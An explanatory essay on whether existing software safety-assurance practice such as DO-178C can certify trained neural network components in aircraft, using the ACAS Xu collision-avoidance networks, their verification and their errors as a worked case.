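# Do learned components need new safety paradigms, or do they fit existing software engineering?

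## What is the dispute about?

Safety engineers disagree about whether their established methods for software can handle learned components or whether these components need methods of their own. Safety engineering means finding out how a machine could hurt people, and designing, testing and documenting it so that the risk stays acceptably low. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial equipment have long followed much the same routine for software. Engineers write down what a program must do, programmers write code to do it, and testers check the code against the written requirements. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from a programmer. Developers collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit them.

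*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, as telling a business-aviation convention in October 2025, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." Assurance here means all the work that justifies confidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Ford reasoned that engineers verify a feature by what it does and how it affects the aircraft's safety, whichever technique implements it. He was referring to networks that are trained on the ground and never change in flight.

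Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, wrote on the agency's *Technical Discipline* web page, last updated on 25 July 2024: "Assuring the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." Read strictly, this statement and Ford's could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. "Such systems" refers to the preceding sentence, which concerns applications that keep improving a system's performance over its operating life, whereas Ford was talking about models that stay fixed.

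The disagreement also appears in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency's head of aviation safety signed two days before that update. The FAA wrote that, for models that stay fixed in service, "existing software and complex hardware guidance is not adequate", but it expected the existing regulations to be adequate. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and the maker to hold the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. The guidance describes how a maker can show this for software. The FAA therefore agrees with Ford about the regulations but not about the methods for meeting them.

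Others favor new methods more strongly. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research body, called machine learning "fundamentally different" from traditional hardware and software when it announced its study of the subject (AVSI, 2020). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) want to extend conventional safety assurance instead of replacing it, and claim only that their extensions "may go some way" to closing the gaps.

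Several of these speakers have a commercial interest in the dispute. A company that makes learned components gains if existing practice suffices, because it can reuse its procedures and need not wait for a new standard. Ford shared his panel with the chief executive of uAvionix, which makes systems that detect other aircraft, and with an engineer from the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation. The reporter, Charlton Evans, is the "certification ambassador" of the outlet that ran the piece. The manufacturers' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, takes the same commercial position in its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, where it asks regulators not to demand more of machine learning than of a conventional system with the same risk profile.

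Some advocates of new methods also have a commercial interest in them. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, originated the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous vehicles and consults in the field, according to WGBH's profile *Philip Koopman*. *Embodied AI Safety*, the Embedded Online Conference's notice for a talk on his recent book, has the subtitle "Reimagining safety engineering" and includes the remark that "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices".

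However, commercial interest explains less than one might expect, because Collins has people on both sides. One of its engineers, Matthew Carrico, chaired the project behind AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), which AVSI introduced with the words "fundamentally different". Another, Darren Cofer, wrote with colleagues from Leonardo and Airbus that machine learning "challenges the foundations" of current certification frameworks, and they listed the difficulties (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

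### Hazards, failures and the path from requirement to test

A function is safety-critical when losing it, or getting a wrong output from it, could injure or kill someone. Jean-Guillaume Durand, the Joby engineer on Ford's panel, described a self-taxiing aircraft that stopped for an unexpected object without pilot input. Detecting the object is safety-critical in that case. Collins's first certifiable learned component only suggests a cruise altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it, so a poor suggestion should do little more than waste fuel.

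A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. For the taxiing aircraft, one hazard is that it rolls toward an object that the detection function has not reported. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states and their causes. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes how civil aviation engineers divide the aircraft into subsystems, list the functions of each, and assess how severe the consequences would be if a function failed. They use five grades of severity, from "catastrophic" down to "no safety effect". Each grade corresponds to an assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work on the function.

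Parts fail in two quite different ways. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks by chance. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, and a spare helps a great deal: if each of two independent units has, say, a one in ten thousand chance of breaking in a given hour, the chance that both break in that hour is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8},$$

or one in a hundred million. A systematic failure comes from an error in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software fails only in this way, since code does not wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. A spare computer with the same code, inputs and timing fails along with the original, and the multiplication above no longer holds.

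The errors of a fixed neural network are systematic. If a network overlooks a grey crate on grey concrete at dusk, every aircraft with the same network will overlook it when its camera produces the same image. Ford's models are deterministic, as he points out, so they belong in the same class as ordinary software, which helps his case. It also means that developers have to find the errors before release, and the routine for conventional software is designed to find design errors.

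That routine runs down from the whole aircraft to its smallest parts and back up again. In the FAA's account, designers begin with requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each system from those, and derive requirements for each item (a single piece of software or hardware) from those in turn. Then they design the item, and verify first the item, then the system, then the aircraft. Take the self-taxiing machine. "The aircraft shall not strike an object while taxiing" leads to a requirement that the taxi system stop in time, which leads to a requirement that the detection software report objects above a certain size at a certain distance. In conventional software the chain continues to statements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Two checks hold it together:

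- Traceability means documented links from each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and back again, so that reviewers can spot a requirement without code or code without a requirement.
- Structural coverage measures how much of the program's code and decision logic the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

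A handful of standards spell out this routine, or parts of it, for different industries:

- DO-178C (2011), which European authorities know as ED-12C, is the accepted guidance for software in civil aircraft.
- IEC 61508 (2010 edition) covers functional safety across industry, meaning the part of safety that depends on control equipment and its software working correctly.
- ISO 26262 (2018 edition) covers functional safety in road vehicles.
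- ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiency in road vehicles: a function works as built and still falls short, as when a camera system cannot see in low sun.

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the aviation standards rest on the assumption that developers can specify behaviour explicitly, trace it, and verify it by deterministic testing. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) similarly criticises the functional safety standards for failing to address what is peculiar to machine learning. An aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov (2026) described it to a design-automation conference in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

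### Training, weights and test sets

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. One can write it as $y = f(x; w)$. In an obstacle detector $x$ is the camera image, $y$ is the verdict (object or no object) and $w$ stands for all the weights together. In the commonest form of training, developers supply images that people have already labelled. A loss function $L(w)$ scores how far the network's verdicts lie from the labels, and the training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

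$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times and stops when the loss is low enough or no longer improves. The developers choose the shape of the network, the data and the stopping point, but nobody chooses an individual weight, so the weights can't be traced to requirements as ordinary code can. The FAA gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, each doing simple arithmetic, and says "those links are broken" because an engineer can't trace any of the weights to a higher-level requirement.

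A network can also fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold back a test set of examples that are never used in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a safety-minded version of this practice, in which two datasets are generated separately, only one is available during learning, and independent testers verify the model before deployment. If the detector misses 20 of 10,000 held-back images that contain an object, the testers can expect it to miss about 0.2% of objects, but only in images like those. Durand told the panel that developers must prove their data represents the whole domain of operation, including its weather, lighting and geometry, which he called "hard, but it's manageable with rigor and documentation."

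Whether a model keeps changing after release also matters. A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters (its weights) no longer change once it is in service. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and calls a model that goes on adapting in operation "learning AI". A maker can assure a frozen model before use and treat each retrained version as a new product that needs assurance again. A model that keeps learning has no fixed version to examine, and in 2024 the FAA expected assurance for such systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly argues that current certification largely suits learned AI, while learning AI will need new regulatory approaches. The current dispute in aviation is therefore about frozen models, with periodic updates as a borderline case. Durand would like developers to be able to make such updates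 without full recertification, and he said that regulators and industry still have to define how.

"Same input, same output every time," Ford said of a frozen model. This determinism lets testers reproduce a failure, and it means their evidence applies to the model that flies, provided that moving it onto the aircraft's computers has not changed its behaviour. But a camera on a moving aircraft almost never produces the same image twice, so testers need to know how the network treats images slightly different from those in the test set, and determinism does not help with that. Wes Ryan, the former FAA certification engineer who moderated the panel, made the same point when he said the challenge is proving predictability, not performance.

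### Three questions that people run together

People who ask whether machine learning needs a new safety paradigm may be asking about the safety of the whole system, the assurance of the learned component inside it, or whether one answer can hold for every kind of model. The arguments and the level of agreement differ across these three questions.

There is little dispute about the system as a whole. The FAA expects to keep its performance-based regulations and its method of assigning assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the system-level safety assessment "largely" stays as it was in the draft aviation standard. Even Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who doubt in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that anyone can make an opaque model trustworthy from the inside, hold that general dependability principles apply to a self-driving car much as they do to older safety-critical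 systems. However, system-level analysis depends on knowing how the parts can fail. One common technique, failure mode and effects analysis, lists each way a part can go wrong and traces the consequences upward. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". If the list of failures is incomplete, the system-level analysis will be too, unless the design protects the system from whatever the component does.

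The main dispute is about component-level practice, and Ford's own description does not quite fit his conclusion. He verifies a feature by its behaviour and not by how engineers implemented it, whereas established software practice also examines the implementation, through traceability and structural coverage. A maker who cannot supply these for a network has to offer other evidence. Collins, whose cruise-altitude network has FAA agreement, spent more than a year working out with the agency what that evidence should be. Part of the dispute is only about whether to call this the old assurance applied with care or a new kind of assurance. The rest concerns severity. Behavioural evidence may well be enough for an advisory function that a pilot can overrule, but it is much less clear that it could be enough for a function whose failure kills people. Bloomfield and Rushby propose treating learned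 components as "untrusted black boxes" and having something outside them check their outputs in operation. This keeps the traditional system-level principles but gives up traditional assurance of the component.

The answer also depends on the kind of model, not only on whether it is frozen. The FAA's roadmap lists three common uses of learned components in aviation: a fast substitute for equations that are too slow to solve in flight, a monitor that recognises features of an image, and a perception tool that makes sense of the surroundings. For the substitute, engineers can often compute the right answer on the ground and compare it with the network's output at as many points as they like. For perception they have no such reference, since nobody has written down in full what every obstacle looks like in every light. Ford's example is of the first sort and Joby's obstacle detector is of the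 last, so the two companies can agree on a stage that nothing needs reinventing while facing very different problems in showing that their components work. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish systems by how much of them is AI, from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". General-purpose language models with little conventional engineering around them are near the far end. For these systems it is hard even to specify what a correct output is, and some of the hazards come from what the system can do when nothing in it has failed.

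## How does a neural network component differ from conventional code?

Advocates of new safety methods claim that a neural network differs from ordinary code in seven ways. They say its output is not repeatable, it has no written specification, nobody can read its weights, structural coverage does not work for it, tiny changes in its input can change its output sharply, it depends on its data, and retraining it to fix one fault can cause another. But ordinary programs also depend on data, switch abruptly at thresholds, and can develop new faults after a repair.

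ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a good test of these claims. Its designers computed the best manoeuvre for millions of encounters between two aircraft and stored the results in a table that was too large for the computers aboard. Researchers then trained experimental networks to reproduce the table in a fraction of the space. Unlike most networks, these had a specification, the table itself, so they help separate the effects of using a network from the effects of having nothing to check it against.

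### Repeatable outputs, unrepeatable training

Ford was right that a frozen network repeats its outputs, apart from numerical effects. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If a network gives two options almost equal scores, that change can reverse their ranking. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that subtle discrepancies can appear when developers train networks with high-performance tools and then run them on limited embedded hardware.

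*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a small case of different programs getting different outputs from the same network. In this annual contest, tools try to prove or disprove statements about networks. A tool that disproves a statement has to record an input that violates it and the network's output for that input. Some recorded outputs were missing or did not match what the organisers' software computed, so the organisers ignored the recorded outputs and recomputed them. Any program that calculates with fractions can produce such mismatches, and engineers deal with them by testing on the hardware that will be used in flight.

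Some writers use "non-deterministic" to describe sensitivity to small input changes rather than a lack of repeatability. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) write that neural networks "do not provide deterministic guarantees on their outputs", but they go on to describe small variations in the input that lead to wrong advice.

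Training a network is much less repeatable than running it. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so two training runs on the same data normally produce different networks. A compiler normally turns the same source code into the same program. A frozen network doesn't need to be trained again, but the difference matters when developers retrain it.

### One test, every line

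Most of the ACAS Xu work uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, then returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three ReLUs are enough to show what happens to structural coverage.

Suppose two sensors measure how fast an obstacle is approaching, in metres per second, and a negative number means that it is moving away. The requirement is to output the larger of the two readings, $a$ and $b$, since that is the more cautious choice. This network does it:

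$$h_1=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,b),\qquad h_3=\max(0,\,-b)$$

$$y=h_1+h_2-h_3$$

The difference $h_2-h_3$ always equals $b$, and $h_1$ adds the amount, if any, by which $a$ exceeds $b$. Suppose training went slightly wrong and the last line came out as $y=h_1+h_2-2h_3$. A tester tries $a=3$ and $b=2$. The units output 1, 2 and 0, so $y=3$, which is correct, and the test has executed every line of the program. But with $a=3$ and $b=-4$, the units output 7, 0 and 4, so $y=7-8=-1$ instead of 3, and an obstacle approaching at 3 metres per second appears to be moving away.

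A programmer would have written "if $a$ is greater than $b$, output $a$; otherwise output $b$". That program has two branches, so a tester needs at least two tests to cover both. The network has no branches to cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that, for networks in general, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

A tester could ask for more and require every unit to be both on (positive) and off (zero) at some point. Two tests would do: $a=3$, $b=2$ turns on the first two units, and $a=-5$, $b=-4$ turns on only the third. The second of these gives $-8$ instead of $-4$, so it exposes the error. In a network with several layers this is weaker, because the effect of one unit depends on which other units are on. The strictest tester would want every on/off pattern, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each unit:

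$$2^3=8,\qquad 2^{10}=1024,\qquad 2^{300}\approx 2\times10^{90}$$

The last figure is for a network with 300 units, the size of each ACAS Xu network. Some patterns can never occur (in the example, $h_2$ and $h_3$ cannot both be on), but the rest are still far too many to test.

Ordinary code can also have too many paths to test. A program with 300 independent "if" statements in a row has $2^{300}$ paths, and no standard requires testers to run them all. Structural coverage is useful in ordinary code because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason, so a reviewer can ask what an untested branch is for. An untested on/off pattern of a network's neurons doesn't correspond to a decision anybody made, so the reviewer has no intended purpose to check it against.

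The weights raise a similar difficulty. In the example, each weight has an obvious purpose because a person chose it. But multiplying the weights going into $h_1$ by ten and dividing the weight coming out of it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. A reviewer could not tell whether the new weights were right without working through the rest of the network. Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces either, but engineers accept it because they can compare its behaviour with readable source code and requirements. A trained network often has no readable version to compare with.

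### Tables, filters and calibration data

Those who think existing practice suffices can reasonably reply that the weights are data and the inference engine, the program that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU rule, is ordinary code. The engine's requirement is simply to compute this formula correctly for any weights. Programmers can trace its code and cover it with tests.

A network's weights fit a category in DO-178C, the guidance for civil aircraft software, called the parameter data item. This is data that influences how the software behaves without changing the executable code, and that the maker manages separately, typically a configuration table or database. The maker may verify the data file separately from the code under certain conditions. For instance, the code must cope with every file of the permitted structure, and the maker must be able to verify all the behaviour that results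 from the file's contents. An inference engine can easily meet the first condition. But nearly everything a network does results from the file's contents, so meeting the second still requires verifying nearly all of the network's behaviour. The category helps to organise the work, but it doesn't make that verification any easier.

The closest conventional counterpart to a neural network is a look-up table, such as the original ACAS Xu logic. Each entry controls what happens in one small range of situations, and an engineer can read, check and correct it without affecting the others. In a network, almost every weight influences almost every output, so nobody can check the weights one at a time.

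Durand, the Joby engineer, prefers a comparison with filters. In the panel that Evans reported, he said that an engineer could tune a filter mathematically or teach it with data, and that both are valid. A simple filter might smooth a noisy speed reading by adding nine tenths of the previous estimate to one tenth of the new reading, so that one number sets its behaviour. Because this filter is linear, its response to a single pulse determines its response to any signal. A ReLU network is linear only while no unit switches on or off, so a few measurements cannot characterise it.

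Calibration data, such as the corrections stored for a temperature sensor, resemble weights in that they come from measurements and not from a programmer. However, a correction has a unit and a plausible range, so a reviewer who finds a correction of 400 degrees knows that something is wrong, and a technician can measure the sensor again. A weight has no unit, and no separate measurement could confirm it.

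Conventional safety-critical software also commonly depends on data, such as table entries, filter constants and calibration values. Engineers can check each of these values by itself, but they can check a network's weights only all together, by examining the network's behavior.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how the networks came about. The system uses seven quantities to choose an advisory: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Designers divided the seven quantities into a grid of 120 million points and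 calculated a score for each advisory at each point. These 600 million scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had thinned out the original table by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues estimated that older certified avionics would need a version smaller than 120 megabytes.

Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes/no questions. Trees of up to 100 megabytes still picked a different advisory than the table did at over 6% of the grid points. One network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table at 2.02% of the points, or some 2.4 million. Yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues credit the network's smoothness. Between grid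 points, the table uses the nearest point, while the network blends gradually from one to the next.

The single network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, each for one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters and six layers of 45 units, though the versions that other researchers later tested have 50 units per layer. The first set had 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues found that the table contained a band of abrupt penalties, which the networks spread across neighbouring situations. They took the penalty out of the training data and added it back with ordinary code. After this and one further change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45.

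A network with an average error of 2% can have a much higher error in the situations that matter. With a standard loss function, Julian and colleagues' large network matched the table's advisory at only 72–74% of the points where that advisory was a turn. Agreement rose to 90–94% when they changed the loss to penalise errors more heavily if those errors could alter the choice of advisory. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 small networks with the tables they had. Agreement was 92–99% where the table's advisory was to carry on, but only 57–70% where it was a turn. Their tables have about 90 million points for each previous advisory, almost four times as many as Julian's in total, so the networks may have been trained on different tables and the lower figures may exaggerate the errors. Both comparisons still show that the networks do worst where an aircraft has to manoeuvre, because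 those situations are rarer and have more complicated boundaries.

### What the verifiers proved

Simulation can sample an enormous number of encounters, but it cannot rule out a bad input between the samples. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about the networks for every input in a range. Their method searches for a counterexample, and if an exhaustive search finds none, the statement holds.

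The three-unit network shows how this is possible. Take all cases where the first and third units are on and the second is off, that is, where $b$ is negative and $a$ is larger than $b$. In the faulty version,

$$y=(a-b)-2(-b)=a+b,$$

while the requirement is $y=a$. The two differ whenever $b$ is not zero, so one line of algebra has settled infinitely many inputs. Within any single on/off pattern the whole network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, can find an input that breaks the requirement or show that there is none.

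Checking all $2^{300}$ patterns this way would be infeasible. Reluplex instead allows temporary violations of the ReLU rule and repairs them later. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repeated repairs to that unit have failed. In practice, this skipped large parts of the search. For every statement, the deepest chains of splits averaged at most 69 of the network's 300 units. The general problem remains very hard in the worst case, because the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

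Katz and colleagues tested ten statements, some on nearly all of the networks and some on only one. Nine years later Boniol and colleagues checked the same statements against the decision tables, separately for each of the five possible previous advisories. The results do not match up neatly:

| Statement | Networks (2017) | Decision tables (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for carrying on stays within a limit | holds on 41 of 45, no answer on 4 | fails for 3 of 5 previous advisories |
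| Same encounter: carrying on is never the worst option | holds on 1, fails on 35 | fails for 3 of 5 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never advise carrying on (two versions) | both hold on all 42 tested | hold for all 5 |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left: strong right turn | holds on the 1 tested | fails for 2 of 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer on the 1 tested | fails for 2 of 5 |
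| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: carry on or repeat the weak left | fails on the 1 tested | holds |
| Three further checks for consistent advice | each holds on the 1 tested | hold for all 5 |

Katz and colleagues found that the network made a real error on the statement about repeating a weak left turn. Its advice differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested. They accepted the 35 failures on "never the worst option" because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers changed their minds about that statement after seeing the results, which also happens with requirements for ordinary software.

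The results in the right-hand column have two limitations. Boniol and colleagues' encoding keeps only the chosen advisory and drops the scores, so it can test only an approximation of the first two statements, which are about scores. Katz and colleagues also claimed the statement about an intruder on the left for only one network, and the failures in the tables may lie in situations that this network never handles. Still, Boniol and colleagues confirmed every counterexample directly in the original tables. They ask whether the true specification is the table or the operational rules that people expect it to follow.

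Katz and colleagues also measured how far the numbers in each of five inputs could shift before the network's advice might change. For one input, the advice stayed the same under any shift of up to 0.1. For another, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. Any collision-avoidance logic is sensitive to small changes at some inputs, because it has to switch from "carry on" to "turn" somewhere, and the table switches abruptly halfway between grid points. Engineers can read the thresholds directly from ordinary code, but they need a solver to find a network's thresholds, and then only around inputs they think to check. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

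These proofs could be wrong because Reluplex uses limited-precision arithmetic, and rounding errors could lead to a false result. Proving something about one output also does little to show whether two aircraft will stay apart over a minute of flight. To address this, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. They rounded the inputs to a finite set of values, started from every possible near collision and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether any normal starting position could lead to one.

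Bak and Tran found collisions within a minute in the system with rounded inputs, and these also occurred with the original networks without rounding. The collisions happened even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In one case the intruder was coming up from behind, and the networks' advice turned the aircraft back into its path. Random simulation would rarely have found such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, an average of 17 per batch ended in a near collision when both aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 when they were changing height relative to each other. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft using the networks flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about half an hour. They point out that a network with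 rounded inputs "behaves like a large lookup table", which makes it much easier to verify.

The analysis covers the networks but not the table, so it does not show whether the networks introduced these collisions. One case looks more like a flaw in the original design, because the system does not react beyond a certain range, and a slow aircraft that starts turning at that range has too little time to get away. If so, a network that reproduced the table perfectly would also have led to a collision.

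Verification tools have improved since 2017. The searches that Katz and colleagues completed took about ten days of computing in total. In the 2025 contest, the time limits for all the questions in any one set, including the ACAS Xu set, could total at most six hours. Seven tools competed on 16 main sets of questions. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". The correct answers are generally not known in advance, and a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance which found that no tool was both scalable and certain to reach an answer.

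### Repair by retraining

Katz and colleagues planned to fix the faulty advice by retraining the network. Repairing ordinary code can also cause new faults, for example when a programmer changes a function that many other parts of the program use, but programmers can find those parts and retest them. Retraining may change a network anywhere, so all the earlier evidence about it, including any proofs, no longer applies.

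Julian and colleagues saw this when they tried to make their large network faster by removing the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retraining the rest after each step. The advisories changed in ways that were "sporadic and global", because a weight in an early layer affects everything after it. The changes were minor with 40% of the connections gone, but at 60% the error rate had doubled. This was harsher than a normal repair, so it is better evidence of where changes appear than of how large they usually are. The effect can also be helpful. When the team removed the band of abrupt penalties from the training data, the networks became more accurate in other regions too, including at close range.

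If a specification exists, developers can enforce it without retraining the network. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes an extra layer that adjusts a network's output whenever that output would break a rule in the specification. With this layer, all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfied every rule that applied to them, and they could lose accuracy only where an accurate answer would have broken a rule.

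Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, use a table of exceptions instead. Their Safety Net runs the network on every grid point in advance, compares the results with the original table and stores the points where the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network otherwise. On simplified versions of the collision-avoidance logic, the networks were right at 97% or more of the points in the best configurations, and the list corrected the rest. The network and list together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Engineers can repair an error by adding an entry to the list, which changes nothing else. The system is guaranteed to match the table only at the grid points. An earlier version from another team checked whole regions between the points,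 but only for a small part of the system.

### Does the missing specification matter more than the network?

The ACAS Xu results suggest that it does, at least for functions like this one. Because a table of correct answers existed, researchers could find, count and correct the networks' errors even though nobody could read the weights. The table also made it possible to do without the network. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes with no errors, using binary decision diagrams, which ask yes/no questions about the input and merge the parts that would give the same answers. On average, their version also ran faster than the networks on every machine where they compared the two. However, it stores only the best advisory, not the scores the system needs to handle several intruders at once.

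In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortcomings of existing standards to a shift from "requirements-driven to data-driven development". This shift hardly took place in ACAS Xu. Its training data came from a calculation that designers had set up to meet their requirements, and the network served only to store the result.

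A network that recognises pedestrians has no such calculation behind it and, like Joby's obstacle detector, no full written description of what it should find. A checker also cannot test every input. The ACAS Xu table has 120 million points, while a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{24000}$ possible versions. Katz and colleagues could write "if the intruder is straight ahead, never advise carrying on" because the inputs to their networks were distances, angles and speeds. A single pixel has no meaning that would allow such a rule.

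Verifiers can prove limited properties of image classifiers. A typical problem in the verification contest is whether any small change to the pixels of one image of a handwritten digit could alter its label. A proof shows that no such change would alter the label, but not that the label is correct or that it would stay the same in an ordinary photograph of the digit from another angle.

Defenders of existing practice can fairly answer that the difficulty comes from the task rather than the network. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, with tuned filters for edges and shapes, would also have no definition of a pedestrian and would judge the result on labelled images. But hand-written detectors were never good enough for many of these tasks, so engineers seldom had to decide whether to trust one with somebody's life. Training made the tasks feasible without supplying a definition.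 In practice, the difference between a network and ordinary code is therefore largest where makers most want to use networks.

Without a specification, the training data and the test set have to define the intended behavior, and they may leave much of it undefined. In the three-unit example, suppose that developers fix the three units, train only the weights in the last line, and use only training and test examples with a positive $b$. The third unit then outputs zero for every example, so its weight has no effect on the loss, and training leaves it at its random starting value. Two training runs can end with this weight at $-1$ and $-2$, producing networks that get every test example right but give different outputs for every obstacle with a negative $b$.

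*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens in realistic systems. The researchers trained models that differed only in details such as the random starting point. The models did equally well on held-out test data but behaved differently under conditions that the test data did not represent. The paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical prediction and genomics. It calls the problem underspecification because the developers' procedure does not determine which of many equally good models they will get. An accuracy figure for one trained model is therefore weak evidence of how its retrained successor will behave outside the test conditions, even if the data and the procedure are the same.

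Later aviation guidance addresses parts of this problem, though not necessarily in response to that paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator wants developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data to the final weights, and to set numerical limits on how much worse it may perform on new data. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model itself, not only the process that produced it. It also asks for data that cover all the valid values of each input, a requirement that would have caught the missing negative speeds in the example. An engineer can check this for two speeds, or for the seven quantities in ACAS Xu, because each has a known range. But for camera images, covering the range of every pixel would not show whether the data include enough people in wheelchairs at dusk.

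## Why does software get assurance levels instead of failure probabilities, and does that suit trained models?

Aircraft safety rules set numerical limits on failure, but for some forty years aviation regulators have declined to assign failure probabilities to software and have graded the rigour of its development instead. Engineers can measure how often a trained detector is wrong, even when nobody can write down the right output for every image, and this error rate looks like the number a safety engineer needs. But those who want to keep existing practice can argue that if conventional software is allowed to fly without a failure probability, a trained model shouldn't need one either.

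### How severity sets the target and the level

The rules require failures to be rarer the worse their effects would be. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), a guidance circular, minor failures may be "probable", major ones must be "improbable", and catastrophic ones, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable". Engineers take the last phrase to mean about one in a billion flight hours. MathPages, a personal website, gives the arithmetic. The chance that a given system failure causes a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours must be below one in a hundred, so

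$$\frac{10^{-2}}{10^{7}\ \text{hours}} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}.$$

These figures were based on a judgement that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million hours, and on a rather arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically.

For hardware, engineers can work towards such a target by combining the known failure rates of parts. The FAA did not ask for this with software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. It referred manufacturers to DO-178A, the 1985 forerunner of DO-178C. DO-178A graded functions as critical, essential or non-essential, and a 1992 revision replaced these grades with five levels, A to E. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the earlier circular, still covers development assurance alongside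 the calculation of probabilities.

Under the current scheme for large passenger aircraft, an objective is a result that the maker has to demonstrate, for example that the code complies with its requirements.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 | every statement, every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
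| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 | every statement and decision |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 | every statement |
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | D | 26 | no structural coverage |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | no structural coverage |

Levels C and A differ by more than the number of objectives. At level A, someone other than the author has to check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of the 62 at level C, and the coverage tests are much more demanding.

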